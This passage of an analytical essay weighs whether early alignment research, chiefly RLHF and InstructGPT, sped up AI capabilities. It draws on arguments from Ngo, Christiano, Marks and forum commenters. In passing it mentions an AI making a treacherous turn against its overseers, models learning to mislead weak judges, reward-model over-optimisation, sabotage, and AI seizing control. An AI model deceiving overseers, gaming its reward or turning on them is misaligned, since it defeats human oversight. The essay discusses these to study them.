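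Lukas wasn't persuaded that Christiano's defence was rationalisation, and he disliked the norm. He accepted that rationalisation was probably common, but he would rather have people earnestly try to work out the effects of their actions, and sometimes fool themselves, than have a community so strict that it rules out many plausibly good projects.

Ngo is right that a charge of bad reasoning doesn't require an estimate of the harm. An auditor can fault a charity for keeping no receipts without knowing whether any money is missing. But Ngo goes further, saying that these rationalisations lay behind "an enormous proportion of total capabilities work" and that the launch of ChatGPT was one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. These are claims about what would have happened otherwise, and his norm would make it hard for a defender to dispute them. Without them, his complaint is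 only that some people reasoned carelessly and with unknown results, which is true of most professions.

Another commenter, Tom, made a charge that falls between these two: researchers lose credibility if they said they would advance alignment more than capabilities and then mostly advanced capabilities, even if the world is better off. Judging this charge requires a comparison, but not an estimate of the total harm. Lukas thought that at any given level of capability, AI was better aligned than it would have been if the safety field had never existed. Tom agreed, but he was comparing the field with what it could easily have done instead, such as staying out of the AI companies. A commenter on the first post attributed the lopsided result to capabilities being much easier to advance, in which case honest people who worked equally hard on both would have got further with capabilities.

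The strongest case that the criticism is deserved concerns how people reasoned and how little of their reasoning they exposed to criticism. Ngo has a good deal of evidence on both points, much of it from people who were there. But these faults don't depend on how famous a project became. A little-known benchmark with a flimsy safety rationale would deserve the same complaint as RLHF, and a scaling paper whose authors never explained themselves might deserve a harsher one. Ngo says he focuses on Christiano because Christiano was the most influential researcher and wrote down his thinking in enough detail to trace, which are sensible reasons to start with him.

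## The case that the research was justified

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano bases his defence of RLHF on a belief he has held since 2015 about what a solution to alignment will probably look like. In the simplest plausible strategies, he writes, people judge an AI system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and the system is trained to act in ways that score well. Someone who instead expects to succeed by writing human values down as a formula has much less reason to care about RLHF, and Christiano expects most disagreements about his research to come from differences like this.

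He didn't think plain RLHF would be enough. People can't easily judge the consequences of a complicated plan. An AI system might also behave well until it could do irreparable damage and then turn on its overseers, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn. But most of the fixes he was considering would still rely on learning from human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. He recalls that before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to doubted that even this kind of learning was practical, so they weren't interested in the harder problems that came after it.

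### A baseline for harder methods

Christiano meant to move on from RLHF quickly. He planned to have it working on language models in the first half of 2018, and to have a first version of iterated amplification, his more ambitious proposal, around the end of that year. Both estimates were about two and a half times too optimistic. He is recalling these plans years later, but his career fits them fairly well. A commenter on *What just happened?* pointed out that he left OpenAI for a small organisation that works on alignment theory, an odd move for someone who mainly wanted prestige. Ngo replied that a few years at a leading AI company bring most of the prestige anyway.

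Christiano first argues that RLHF gave harder research something to improve on. Suppose a researcher proposes an elaborate method for supervising AI systems that deceive their judges. A sceptical colleague will ask why she doesn't just have people rate the answers. If nobody has tried that, she can only predict that it would fail, and Christiano thinks the safety community has taken such weak predictions too seriously. He also says a lot of earlier alignment research was necessary only if RLHF needed an impossible number of human judgements. Once 900 judgements had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, there was less reason to do that research.

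The other main benefit Christiano cites is practical experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work, and Christiano replies that some of them are hardly more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters. He thinks engineers can make complicated methods work if they build them in small steps and test each one. A safety field that refused to do anything commercially useful might do no engineering at all, and then have nobody able to implement a solution if a theorist found one.

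Some critics think RLHF hides problems because it removes the symptoms of bad behaviour and leaves the causes. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without it. They can also use deliberately weak judges, and have stronger ones check the results, to watch a model learn to mislead its overseers. The over-optimised summaries that Stiennon and colleagues produced in 2020, which the reward model scored highly and people didn't, are a small example of this kind of failure. He responds to the concern that RLHF creates a false sense of security by arguing that developers who ran into superficial faults would have adopted it later or patched the faults some other way, rather than looking for deeper solutions.

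These are good reasons to build RLHF in a laboratory but weaker reasons to put it in a product, because a research prototype would have supplied the baseline and much of the engineering experience. Christiano says little about this difference, although he mentions that some of his team later applied the method in production.

He doesn't defend all RLHF research, because he thinks it too should address an important failure. A project that only made a chatbot more pleasant would have trouble meeting that standard. He would like to see work on training models to answer correctly when their overseers can't easily judge the answer, and on finding cases in which a model seems to know something it isn't telling its users. He expects critics to raise the same objections to improvements to RLHF as they did to the original, but he tentatively thinks such improvements do more good than harm.

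### Marks's reply to Ngo

Sam Marks of Anthropic reviewed Ngo's examples of what Christiano had chosen to work on and thought he would have made the same choices. Marks has a personal interest in the question, since Ngo's conclusion would count against his own job. But he also makes an argument that Christiano only touches on, about how avoiding capabilities research would affect the science.

Marks doesn't think alignment and capabilities are really separate subjects. Anyone who studies one will keep running into questions about the other. Some safety researchers avoid those questions, which Marks thinks makes it hard to do good science. Others answer them in secret, so nobody outside can check or use the answers.

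He is especially critical of the idea that Christiano should have skipped RLHF and gone straight to debate between AI systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 60 per cent of hard questions correctly before training and 80 per cent after training by debate. Training by debate also gives the model many human judgements to learn from. If plain RLHF with the same number of judgements reaches 78 per cent, debate itself has added only two points, but researchers who skipped RLHF would credit it with all 20.

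Ngo replied that he didn't want to forbid any questions. He thought researchers who only ask whether a method works learn very little from the answer, and he would rather they studied debate with the curiosity that Darwin brought to birds and beetles. That approach is appealing, but it doesn't solve the baseline problem, because a curious researcher would also want to know whether the debating had any effect.

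To show why Ngo should count the benefits of safety research, Marks described several ways in which AI could be in a worse state at its present level of ability:

- Current systems could do a great deal of damage, he thinks, and they mostly refrain, though he admits that they sometimes do a moderate amount.
- They write out something close to their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor.
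- They are of some use on tasks that no program can score, such as investigating why another AI system misbehaved.

Marks thinks the decision to build AI from language models contributed a lot to all three. He also thinks safety research has made the models less likely to sabotage the people working with them.

Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of this to luck. Marks accepted that luck needed to be separated from useful work, but neither of them did this. Another commenter objected that Marks seemed to be comparing reality with a world that had the same models, released at the same rate, but without the work that made them well behaved. The commenter argued that a company that sells a badly behaved model invites lawsuits and regulation, and one that can't sell its model has less money to train the next. On this view, some of the havoc that Marks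 credited safety research with preventing would not have been possible without that research.

Marks thinks there is some chance that developers can safely build a series of AI systems, each helping to make the next one safe. If so, a model that is slightly less inclined to sabotage and slightly better at safety work is worth a good deal, because its successor benefits too. A commenter argued that if AI systems end up doing most of the alignment research, the field can do more good than harm overall even if it now advances capabilities more than alignment. Ngo objects that nobody can measure how close an AI system is to seizing control, so a company following this plan could believe it was working until it failed.

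### Techniques that pay for themselves

An *alignment tax* is whatever a developer has to give up, in performance or money, to make a model do what people want. Ouyang and colleagues hoped to keep it low so that companies would accept it. Some alignment researchers want to go further and find techniques with a *negative alignment tax*, which make a model both safer and more useful, so that even a company that didn't care about safety would adopt them. RLHF is an early example, because it makes a model better at following instructions and also less willing to explain how to make anthrax. Supporters of this approach accept that developers can't rely on RLHF to do this perfectly, or to work on much more powerful systems. They argue that companies will keep developing powerful AI regardless, so the safety techniques most likely to spread are the ones companies have other reasons to want.

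A critic of this argument said that judging safety one model at a time ignores what the technique does to society. A social media company could use RLHF to train a model that removes spam accounts, but the critic thought a spammer could more easily use it to train bots that sound human and persuade people to buy things. A technique that makes AI more valuable also encourages companies to build more AI, including the kinds that nobody knows how to control.

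Christiano dislikes slowing AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones. He also says RLHF doesn't add much to the abilities that make AI dangerous, and speeds up AI development only indirectly, by making the systems more useful. He thinks that because safety researchers are few and aren't trying to advance capabilities, their accidental contribution should usually be a small part of the total.

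The problem with a negative alignment tax is that the more profitable a technique is, the less it needs safety researchers to develop it. One commenter on Ngo's essay argued that companies eventually fix any fault their customers can see. Safety researchers who fix it first therefore gain little, and lose years they could have spent on problems that don't show up in a product. Marks partly agrees, saying that people who don't care much about safety can often do the alignment work that goes into products. He still wants safety researchers to do some of it, so that they learn how real systems are trained and don't overlook simple improvements.

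If another group would have developed RLHF two years later, Christiano's work is responsible for only two years of acceleration and two years of any safety benefit from having it early. A commenter accused people who think acceleration makes AI safer of "a kind of accounting fraud" for treating the good effects as counterfactual and the bad ones as inevitable. Someone else replied that the same rule has to apply to both kinds of effect. That is right, and Christiano can accept it, but his defence then requires safety researchers to have made better use of the extra two years than the companies did.

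Another commenter was willing to concede much more about acceleration, and argued that even if every unit of safety research came with a unit of capabilities research, that would be better than the status quo. Suppose the world produces 50 units of capabilities research and one unit of safety research a year, and AI becomes dangerous after 1,000 units of capabilities research. By then there will be 20 units of safety research. If a new project adds one unit of each every year, AI becomes dangerous slightly sooner, but there will be about 39 units of safety research by then. The project would leave less safety research than before only if it produced more than 50 units of capabilities research for each unit of safety research.

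This result is surprisingly strong, and it explains how someone could do work with a clear conscience while knowing it helped capabilities. But nobody knows how to count the units, as a reply to the commenter pointed out, and researchers are likely to overvalue the safety part of their own work. The example also assumes that the project has little effect on everyone else. If it results in a product that leads investors to double the world's spending on capabilities, the fifty becomes a hundred, the danger arrives in about ten years instead of twenty, and the whole gain disappears.

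### The overhang argument

Christiano also thinks that delaying AI would have achieved less than his critics suppose. He argues that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and then more abrupt as they realised what AI could do and rushed to exploit it. This is an argument about overhang, an unused stock of compute, data or technique that could allow sudden progress once someone uses it. For the same reason, he would rather the first AI powerful enough to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion.

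*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* makes a similar argument about publishing what AI systems can and can't do. It argues that publishing this information significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI, even though it may attract more investment. If language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, are weak only because few people have worked on them, it argues that investing in them now would use up the easy improvements, which it compares to dry tinder, and slow down progress later.

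Suppose that, with a certain training method, an AI system needs 100 units of computing power to be useful and 1,600 to be dangerous. The world has 100 units at the start of 2030, and the amount doubles every year. If researchers discover the method in 2030, they can build a useful system immediately but have to wait four years for enough computing power to build a dangerous one. If they discover it in 2033, the world already has 800 units, and the dangerous system is only a year away. The dangerous system arrives in 2034 either way, but the earlier discovery gives people four years instead of one to study useful systems and pass laws about them.

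The example is generous to Christiano because it assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever AI can do. Ngo thinks the argument fails here, because people who saw what AI could do have paid for an enormous amount of hardware. He quotes figures showing that AI investment made up 39 per cent of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now spend more on capital than the whole world invests in oil and gas production.

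Suppose, then, that investors respond to the first useful system by building chip factories. The factories take a year to open, and afterwards computing power doubles every six months. The late discovery is unaffected, because the dangerous system arrives just as the factories open. The early discovery now looks quite different:

| Invented scenario | Useful system | Dangerous system | Time between them | Time for the last doubling |
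|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early discovery, investors don't respond | 2030 | 2034 | 4 years | 12 months |
| Late discovery | 2033 | 2034 | 1 year | 12 months |
| Early discovery, investors respond | 2030 | Mid-2032 | 2½ years | 6 months |

People still have more time between the useful system and the dangerous one, but the dangerous one arrives eighteen months sooner. The last doubling, when the available systems are most like the dangerous one, takes half as long. This is a problem for Christiano in particular, because he expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen when systems are much closer to posing a risk. If he is right, the final column matters more than the one before it.

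A commenter defending the overhang argument said Ngo had misread it. The claim was that doing research earlier would make progress slower at any given level of capability, even though it would make AI more capable on any given date. They conceded that investment in hardware could undermine even this version, depending on the timing. Another commenter thought chip factories were already at capacity, so more money wouldn't produce many more chips soon. Someone who had once found the argument extremely convincing said recent events were reasonable evidence against it. They now thought that if the boom in language models had started four years later, the extra four years of ordinary progress in chips wouldn't have made it move much faster.

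Ngo's other objection is that if AI systems start improving their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips, work that people justified as using up spare hardware will have brought the decisive phase closer without any benefit. Ngo doesn't expect this to happen, but several prominent safety researchers, including Christiano, now take the possibility seriously. Marks found the objection persuasive and called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

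He may have conceded too much. As the commenter who defended the argument pointed out, AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and for their experiments. If they take over the research when the world has 400 units of computing power, they can run half as many experiments as they could with 800, and will probably improve more slowly. So the software objection doesn't refute the overhang argument by itself, but it does make the timing of the hardware boom more important. Another commenter expected AI to begin improving itself during the steepest part of that boom, probably within two or three years, and concluded that attempts to use up the overhang had been about as badly timed as possible, while admitting that this was still uncertain.

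Ngo also distrusts the argument because people can apply it to almost anything. Someone who wants to speed up algorithms assumes that hardware will be the bottleneck later, and someone who wants more investment assumes the bottleneck will be something else. If safety researchers find a reason to accelerate every input, nothing is left to slow AI down. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". He asked the argument's defender for the best written version because he suspected that different people were defending different versions. The defender didn't know of a great one and thought Christiano's posts were probably the best.

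In his defence of RLHF, Christiano makes the argument in four sentences and doesn't estimate how much new hardware an early success would pay for. He claims only that these effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF, which is less than some people have used the argument to claim. Some of that benefit remains, so he still needs the research to have taught safety researchers enough to outweigh it.

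## The case that criticism follows visibility rather than harm

Christiano has received more detailed criticism than anyone else in this dispute, and he has also published more of his reasoning than almost anyone else. He may draw more criticism because critics mostly respond to what they can see, while equally harmful work goes unnoticed. People who disagree about much else, including Ngo, Kulveit and Marks, have made parts of this argument.

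Criticism can follow visibility rather than harm even if every critic is fair. Suppose project A brings dangerous AI ten days closer and 10,000 people know about it, while project B brings it twenty days closer and only 500 people know. Suppose too that people react in proportion to the harm, so 1% of those who know about A publish a complaint, and 2% of those who know about B. A then draws 100 complaints and B draws ten, even though B did twice the damage.

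### The ancestors of a famous product

In November 2022, the early RLHF papers became part of the history of ChatGPT, but little else about them changed. Ngo says in *What just happened?* that the alignment community had very rarely discussed its reluctance to challenge AI companies before then. Most of the projects he lists as harmful were precursors to famous chatbots. They include Sparrow, which mattered for Google's Gemini, and Anthropic's early assistant, which became Claude.

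Ngo also describes a project with no such descendants. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who had given talks warning about the risks of AGI, started a secretive "AGI team" there that some colleagues nicknamed the danger team. For a while it was developing Gaia, a virtual world where artificial agents would hunt and eat each other, in the hope that they would become intelligent roughly as animals had. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it and gives it a short paragraph. Anyone who thinks it reckless to build AGI before knowing how to control it should object to Gaia about as strongly as to GPT-3. But Gaia also seems to have done no damage, so a critic who cared only about harm would ignore it too.

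Amodei's reputation is better evidence, because it changed without any change in his work. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises him for scaling up GPT before he founded Anthropic. The critic had thought of Amodei as a safety researcher for years, and was surprised to learn from Karen Hao's book how large his role had been, though his name was already on the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers. The critic evidently cared about the effects of the work, but connected it to Amodei only after reading a journalist's account.

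### Published reasons

Ngo can trace Christiano's thinking because Christiano wrote it down. In *What just happened?*, Ngo warns that many other people influenced events in "less legible ways that make accountability harder". Around 2018, for instance, Amodei wrote but never released a long document arguing for his "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly that large amounts of computing power would take AI most of the way to AGI. Ngo has the impression that Carl Shulman, who once worked at MIRI, had some of the same ideas as Amodei about how to do alignment research but didn't explain them publicly until much later.

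The effect is clear in Ngo's essay. He can't remember whether the ChatGPT team justified its launch on safety grounds, and can only guess that they thought someone else would do it, but he closely examines Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF. Similarly, he thinks many people misused the overhang argument, but both of the passages he quotes at length are by Christiano.

This explains very well why one researcher gets so much of the detailed criticism. But publishing one's reasons may not be a disadvantage overall, since it also attracts defenders. Marks read Christiano's old arguments and thought they mostly looked solid in retrospect, a judgment he couldn't have made about a document that Amodei kept private.

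Marks's own work may be getting harder to examine. He says he publishes less of it than he used to, partly because much of it is routine and partly because some of it would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some of it also makes the models more commercially valuable. Critics of capability externalities would want to read that work, but to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race.

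### Employers, funders and friends

Some people who know about harmful work keep quiet. Ngo thinks people flinch from criticising the powerful, or even from feeling cynical about them, and that the alignment community's habit of assuming good faith made this worse.

The most concrete account of how a company discouraged controversy comes from the former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff who commented on *What just happened?*. The aim was to get favourable attention or none. Staff monitored what researchers said outside the company, and either refused requests that looked risky or edited the material. A researcher who caused a controversy could expect a stern email or a surprise meeting, followed by closer monitoring. The commenter blames middle layers of the organisation rather than its leaders, and says things improved after months of internal lobbying. The commenter still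 felt too cautious to say much more about DeepMind's distrust of other laboratories.

This is a first-hand account, but it is mostly about discussing existential risk in public, and stopping researchers from discussing extinction is different from stopping them from criticising a paper. The evidence about funders is thinner. One commenter predicted that if Anthropic gave away $5 billion, the money would go to people who already had status or who courted the donors. That is plausible and would give people a reason to be polite, but it is a guess.

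People also stay silent for more innocent reasons. Marks avoids publicly denouncing or cheering for groups because he wants readers to take his words at face value, rather than as moves in a power struggle. The pressure also sometimes works against the companies. Two commenters said that in their circles, having worked on capabilities at a leading AI company counts heavily against a person. Someone in those circles might find it awkward to defend RLHF.

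Fear of powerful companies also wrongly predicts which works get criticised. RLHF and GPT-3 came from the most prominent AI company of the period, whereas critics who were mainly afraid would have criticised smaller companies. Fear probably better explains when criticism appears and who writes it. Ngo published his essay after leaving OpenAI, with money and prestige from having worked there, and he accepts that this should make people more sceptical of his advice to give them up.

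### Steps not taken

Kulveit's complaint that people get "~zero credit for steps not taken" applies to careers as well as ideas. Ngo praises Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned publicly about the risks of AI, as an example of integrity. Kulveit points out that Kokotajlo had to join OpenAI first. Had he been more far-sighted, he would have stayed away, and hardly anyone would have listened to him. Another commenter on *What just happened?* added that people who refuse to work at AI companies usually look just like people who couldn't get hired.

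Marks makes the related point that the effects of doing something are easier to observe than the effects of not doing it, so people looking back on their careers will tend to overrate action. Both he and Kulveit are discussing missing credit, and getting from there to misplaced blame takes another step. If the history leaves out the people who held back, readers can't tell how unusual those who went ahead were, or whether holding back would have achieved anything.

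One commenter suggested a technical fix in which a researcher with a dangerous idea would publish its *hash*, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal its contents. When somebody else published the idea, the researcher could release the original text, and anyone could check that it produced the same code. Someone who had considered doing this replied that proving the idea had been good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. Another commenter thought that having an idea was a small part of the difficulty of advancing capabilities. A hash from early 2023 would show that Kulveit's group had thought of giving models a scratchpad, but not that the group could have made it work.

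The best-known example of a withheld idea is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its working before it answers. If asked how many legs seven hens and three dogs have, a model that first writes that the hens have 14 and the dogs have 12 is more likely to reach 26 than one that answers at once.

Ngo's second-hand understanding is that Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who experiments with language models, knew about chain-of-thought more than a year before it became mainstream and didn't publicise it widely for fear of speeding up AI. There is a first-hand account for EleutherAI, a loose online collective that trained and released its own language models. It comes from the commenter who had argued against WebGPT's safety rationale at OpenAI, and who was one of the main people urging EleutherAI not to publicise chain-of-thought. The commenter now finds it unclear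 whether this made any difference, isn't sure about doing it again, and doesn't consider it great evidence for Ngo's position.

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) made a much bolder claim about the same technique. It argued that anyone who wants to speed up AI for the sake of safety should need much better evidence than people usually ask for. It said chain-of-thought took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models, and that the gap "drastically slowed down progress". In the discussion below it, a commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind asked why Conjecture believed this.

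The dates give Conjecture little support. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper that made the technique famous came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. People who discovered it on GPT-3 were so at most about a year and a half ahead, which fits Ngo's account of Janus better than "a few years". A gap between discovery and publication also doesn't show that anyone kept the technique secret, since players of a game may not write papers.

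If the doubter from EleutherAI is right that others would soon have found chain-of-thought, then keeping quiet about it achieved little, and publishing it would have done little harm. A critic who praises Janus for staying silent has to believe that one person's silence can matter. A defender who calls RLHF inevitable should be slow to claim much credit for ideas that safety researchers withheld.

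MIRI's restraint is easier to confirm because MIRI announced it. Its *2018 update* (2018) introduced new research directions and a policy of not disclosing results by default, and its *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy covered its research overall. Ngo attributes the policy to concern about capability externalities, but outsiders can't judge whether the results would have advanced capabilities, or whether there was much to withhold. The secrecy doesn't seem to have hurt recruitment straight away. In the review, about six months after announcing the policy, MIRI reported that it was still talking to many promising candidates and would most likely make six to eight hires by the end of 2019. But MIRI already had a reputation, unlike Kulveit's small group in Prague.

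Conjecture also made non-disclosure its default, because it thought serious alignment work on existing kinds of AI was almost certain to produce ideas for making AI more capable. Outsiders can give an organisation some credit for adopting such a rule, even though they can't inspect the results.

Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had roughly 50 employees. Amodei knew that releasing it could bring fame and fortune, but he decided against it because he worried about the consequences. In a February 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, he said he had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as calling the decision "very commercially expensive".

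There is little reason to doubt that an early Claude existed. The evidence for why Anthropic held it back comes largely from Amodei, who benefits from the story. A commenter on *What just happened?* had also heard the story from other people, and asked for confirmation from someone "less-conflicted". Ngo, who is generally critical of Anthropic, accepts the story and gives the company credit for it. The commenter thought the decision might be one of the most consequential in the history of AI safety, and wondered whether it was the right one. If Anthropic had released Claude first, it might now have the public influence that OpenAI has.

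Amodei's restraint is a counterexample to the claim that steps not taken leave no trace. It appears in a magazine profile and a popular podcast because Anthropic became famous and he talks about it. Restraint seems to go unnoticed without publicity, just as harm does. Unpublicized restraint can even draw unfair blame, as when Ngo criticized Amodei over the scaling-law paper, which OpenAI had apparently delayed, and later retracted the criticism.

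### What each explanation predicts

A simpler rival explanation is that critics complain most about RLHF and the large models because these did the most to speed up AI. ChatGPT brought far more money into the field than an obscure safety benchmark did, so it would be odd if both drew the same criticism. On this view, fame is mostly a result of impact, and people know about GPT-3 because of what it could do.

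Both explanations therefore predict that famous work will attract more criticism than obscure work, and finding this pattern supports neither. They disagree about works whose fame and effects don't match:

| Comparison | If criticism follows visibility | If criticism follows impact |
|---|---|---|
| A little-known work with a large effect | Little criticism until someone popularises the story | Criticism from specialists, even if outsiders never hear of it |
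| A famous work with a small effect | Heavy criticism that continues after evidence of the small effect appears | Criticism that fades as the evidence appears |
| Two similar methods, one of them in a hit product | Much more criticism of the one in the hit product | A gap only as large as the difference in their effects |
| Two works with equal effects, one with a published rationale | More criticism of the one with the rationale | About the same for each |

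Whether criticism of RLHF followed visibility or harm depends on how much RLHF sped up AI, which people still dispute. If larger models did more, as Christiano believes, his long published defence of RLHF is a good explanation of why the forums concentrated on it rather than on larger models. If RLHF was essential to ChatGPT's success, the critics may have been responding sensibly to harm.

GPT-3 is a problem for the visibility explanation because it was famous but drew less detailed criticism than RLHF. Supporters can reply that nobody published a defence of GPT-3 for critics to attack, and that the scaling-law papers were neglected because the public never used them. But with several mechanisms to choose from, they can explain almost any pattern after the fact. People who favour the impact explanation can do the same by assuming that any neglected work had little effect. To avoid this,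 both sides would have to estimate a work's effect before counting the complaints about it.

Ngo's essay suggests that visibility and harm can both explain criticism. Once he began examining the history, he criticised Gopher and Sparrow, which most ChatGPT users have never heard of. He also praised Anthropic's early interpretability research, which was well known in the field, so he didn't criticise projects just for being famous. Critics may examine projects because they are visible, then base what they say on the harm they think those projects did. If so, unfairness would be most likely among projects that few people have examined, such as a chatbot that came out after ChatGPT or a benchmark that only developers use.

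## How much human feedback contributed to ChatGPT and the investment that followed

Blaming RLHF for speeding up AI assumes both that ChatGPT would have been much less successful without it and that ChatGPT's success brought powerful AI closer. If a chatbot trained some other way would have caused the same excitement, RLHF isn't responsible for that excitement. If the excitement led to very little investment, RLHF's role in causing it hardly matters.

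The most detailed argument about RLHF's contribution took place in early 2023, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano's main opponent was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and who estimated ChatGPT's effect on investment at $10 billion. Habryka wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that a ChatGPT trained only on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. Ngo endorses Habryka's objections in *What just happened?*.

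### What the InstructGPT experiment measured

The InstructGPT experiment is the closest thing to a published test of how much human feedback contributed. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them write good answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations to produce a supervised model. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was an efficient way to collect a lot of data for the reward model. The team then trained the supervised model further, using RLHF on these rankings, to produce InstructGPT.

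One of their examples gives a sense of the improvement over plain GPT-3. The prompt asks, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with a list of other stories one might write, as though the request came from a page of writing exercises. InstructGPT wrote about the frog. (The team chose the prompt to make a point, but didn't pick the best answers to it.)

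The most quoted result is that labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ngo cites this result to dispute Christiano's claim about good dialogues. He quotes OpenAI on the result and adds in brackets that the larger model had received supervised fine-tuning, citing the chart at the front of the InstructGPT paper.

Ngo has misread the chart. It has separate lines for plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, the supervised models, and two versions of the RLHF models. Its vertical axis shows how often labellers preferred each model to the largest supervised one, which may have caused the confusion. Ouyang and colleagues write that the two models in the famous comparison, GPT-3 and the small InstructGPT model that beat it, share an architecture and differ only because InstructGPT was fine-tuned on human data. That GPT-3 had no fine-tuning,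 so the result doesn't show whether supervised training would have been enough.

The paper includes the comparison Ngo's argument needs, and the result partly supports him. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter supervised model about 73 per cent of the time. With that clear an advantage, a company choosing between the two would want the RLHF model.

But the supervised stage seems to have mattered about as much. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, and labellers rated the results somewhat above plain GPT-3. These two versions won only 27 and 30 per cent of comparisons with the supervised model. Plain GPT-3 would presumably have won no more often, so the supervised model probably beat it by about as much as InstructGPT beat the supervised model. This suggests that RLHF accounted for about half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

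Even that may overstate the benefit of RLHF a little, because the RLHF model used the contractors' rankings as well as their demonstrations. If they had spent the same hours writing more demonstrations, the supervised model might have closed some of the gap. Ouyang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The team partly tested Beth Barnes's objection that the model had been trained on the tastes of the people judging it. They hired a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers. The team also divided the original labellers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the excluded group 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for labellers whose data was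 used in training.

So InstructGPT had learned more than the preferences of 40 particular people, but it may still have learned those of paid contractors, since the second group came from the same suppliers. None of the labellers had written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted.

Applying the InstructGPT results to ChatGPT requires a further inference. Only about 8 per cent of the prompts that labellers ranked were chat. InstructGPT also followed most instructions, including harmful ones, because the team had told labellers to put helpfulness first during training. The team left refusals for later work. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether RLHF was necessary to stop a public chatbot from embarrassing its owner, which turned out to be a large part of the argument about RLHF's contribution.

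Ouyang and colleagues' largest RLHF model took 60 petaflop/s-days to train, about 1.6 per cent of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and the supervised model took 4.9. They concluded that, at least for the requests OpenAI's customers were making, investing in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. They meant this to encourage alignment research, but a critic could quote it as evidence that RLHF was a good commercial investment.

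### Whether another method would have been enough

Christiano preferred to compare two later OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. He had seen head-to-head comparisons suggesting a real but modest difference between them.

This comparison may not isolate the effect of RLHF. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might have improved text-davinci-003 in other ways at the same time, and that OpenAI had said models with the same training method could differ in their training data. The two models could even have started from different base models.

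The other problem is that text-davinci-002 used human feedback too. According to a commenter who had read OpenAI's index of its models, people rated the outputs of earlier models, and OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on the highest-rated ones. Some people would call this a kind of RLHF. The comparison might show that reinforcement learning adds little to a model that has already learned from people's ratings, but it can't show that the ratings added little. Christiano invented a method that uses both human ratings and reinforcement learning, so a critic could fairly hold him responsible for either.

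People who had used the models disagreed about how much better ChatGPT felt. One commenter had run several small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found the results unimpressive, then tried ChatGPT on the day of its release and quickly thought it was much better at dialogue. Another thought the main improvement was that ChatGPT kept track of longer conversations, but didn't know what had caused it. Someone suggested that ChatGPT could read more text at once, which would be an ordinary engineering improvement unrelated to RLHF.

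Others thought ChatGPT's accessibility mattered more than the quality of its answers. It was free and anyone could type into it, whereas OpenAI had aimed its earlier models at developers. Christiano also thought the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so a lot of people discovered several years of progress at once. On this account, the surprise credited to RLHF was a reaction to progress that had accumulated since 2020.

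The release dates offer some support for this. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which used RLHF, a few days before ChatGPT, and the excitement was about ChatGPT. But a few days is too short to show that text-davinci-003 would have remained obscure, and the dates don't show that a free chatbot without RLHF would have been popular.

Stronger evidence for Christiano's view came in May 2023. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning or preference data. People judged its answers equal to or better than text-davinci-003's in 65 per cent of cases, and equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent. Zhou and colleagues argued that a model learns almost everything in its original training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it what style to answer in.

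A small, carefully chosen set of examples can evidently improve a model greatly. But LLaMA was trained on far more text than GPT-3, so the comparison with text-davinci-003 mixes the effect of fine-tuning with that of a better-trained base model. Zhou and colleagues also admitted that their model was less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

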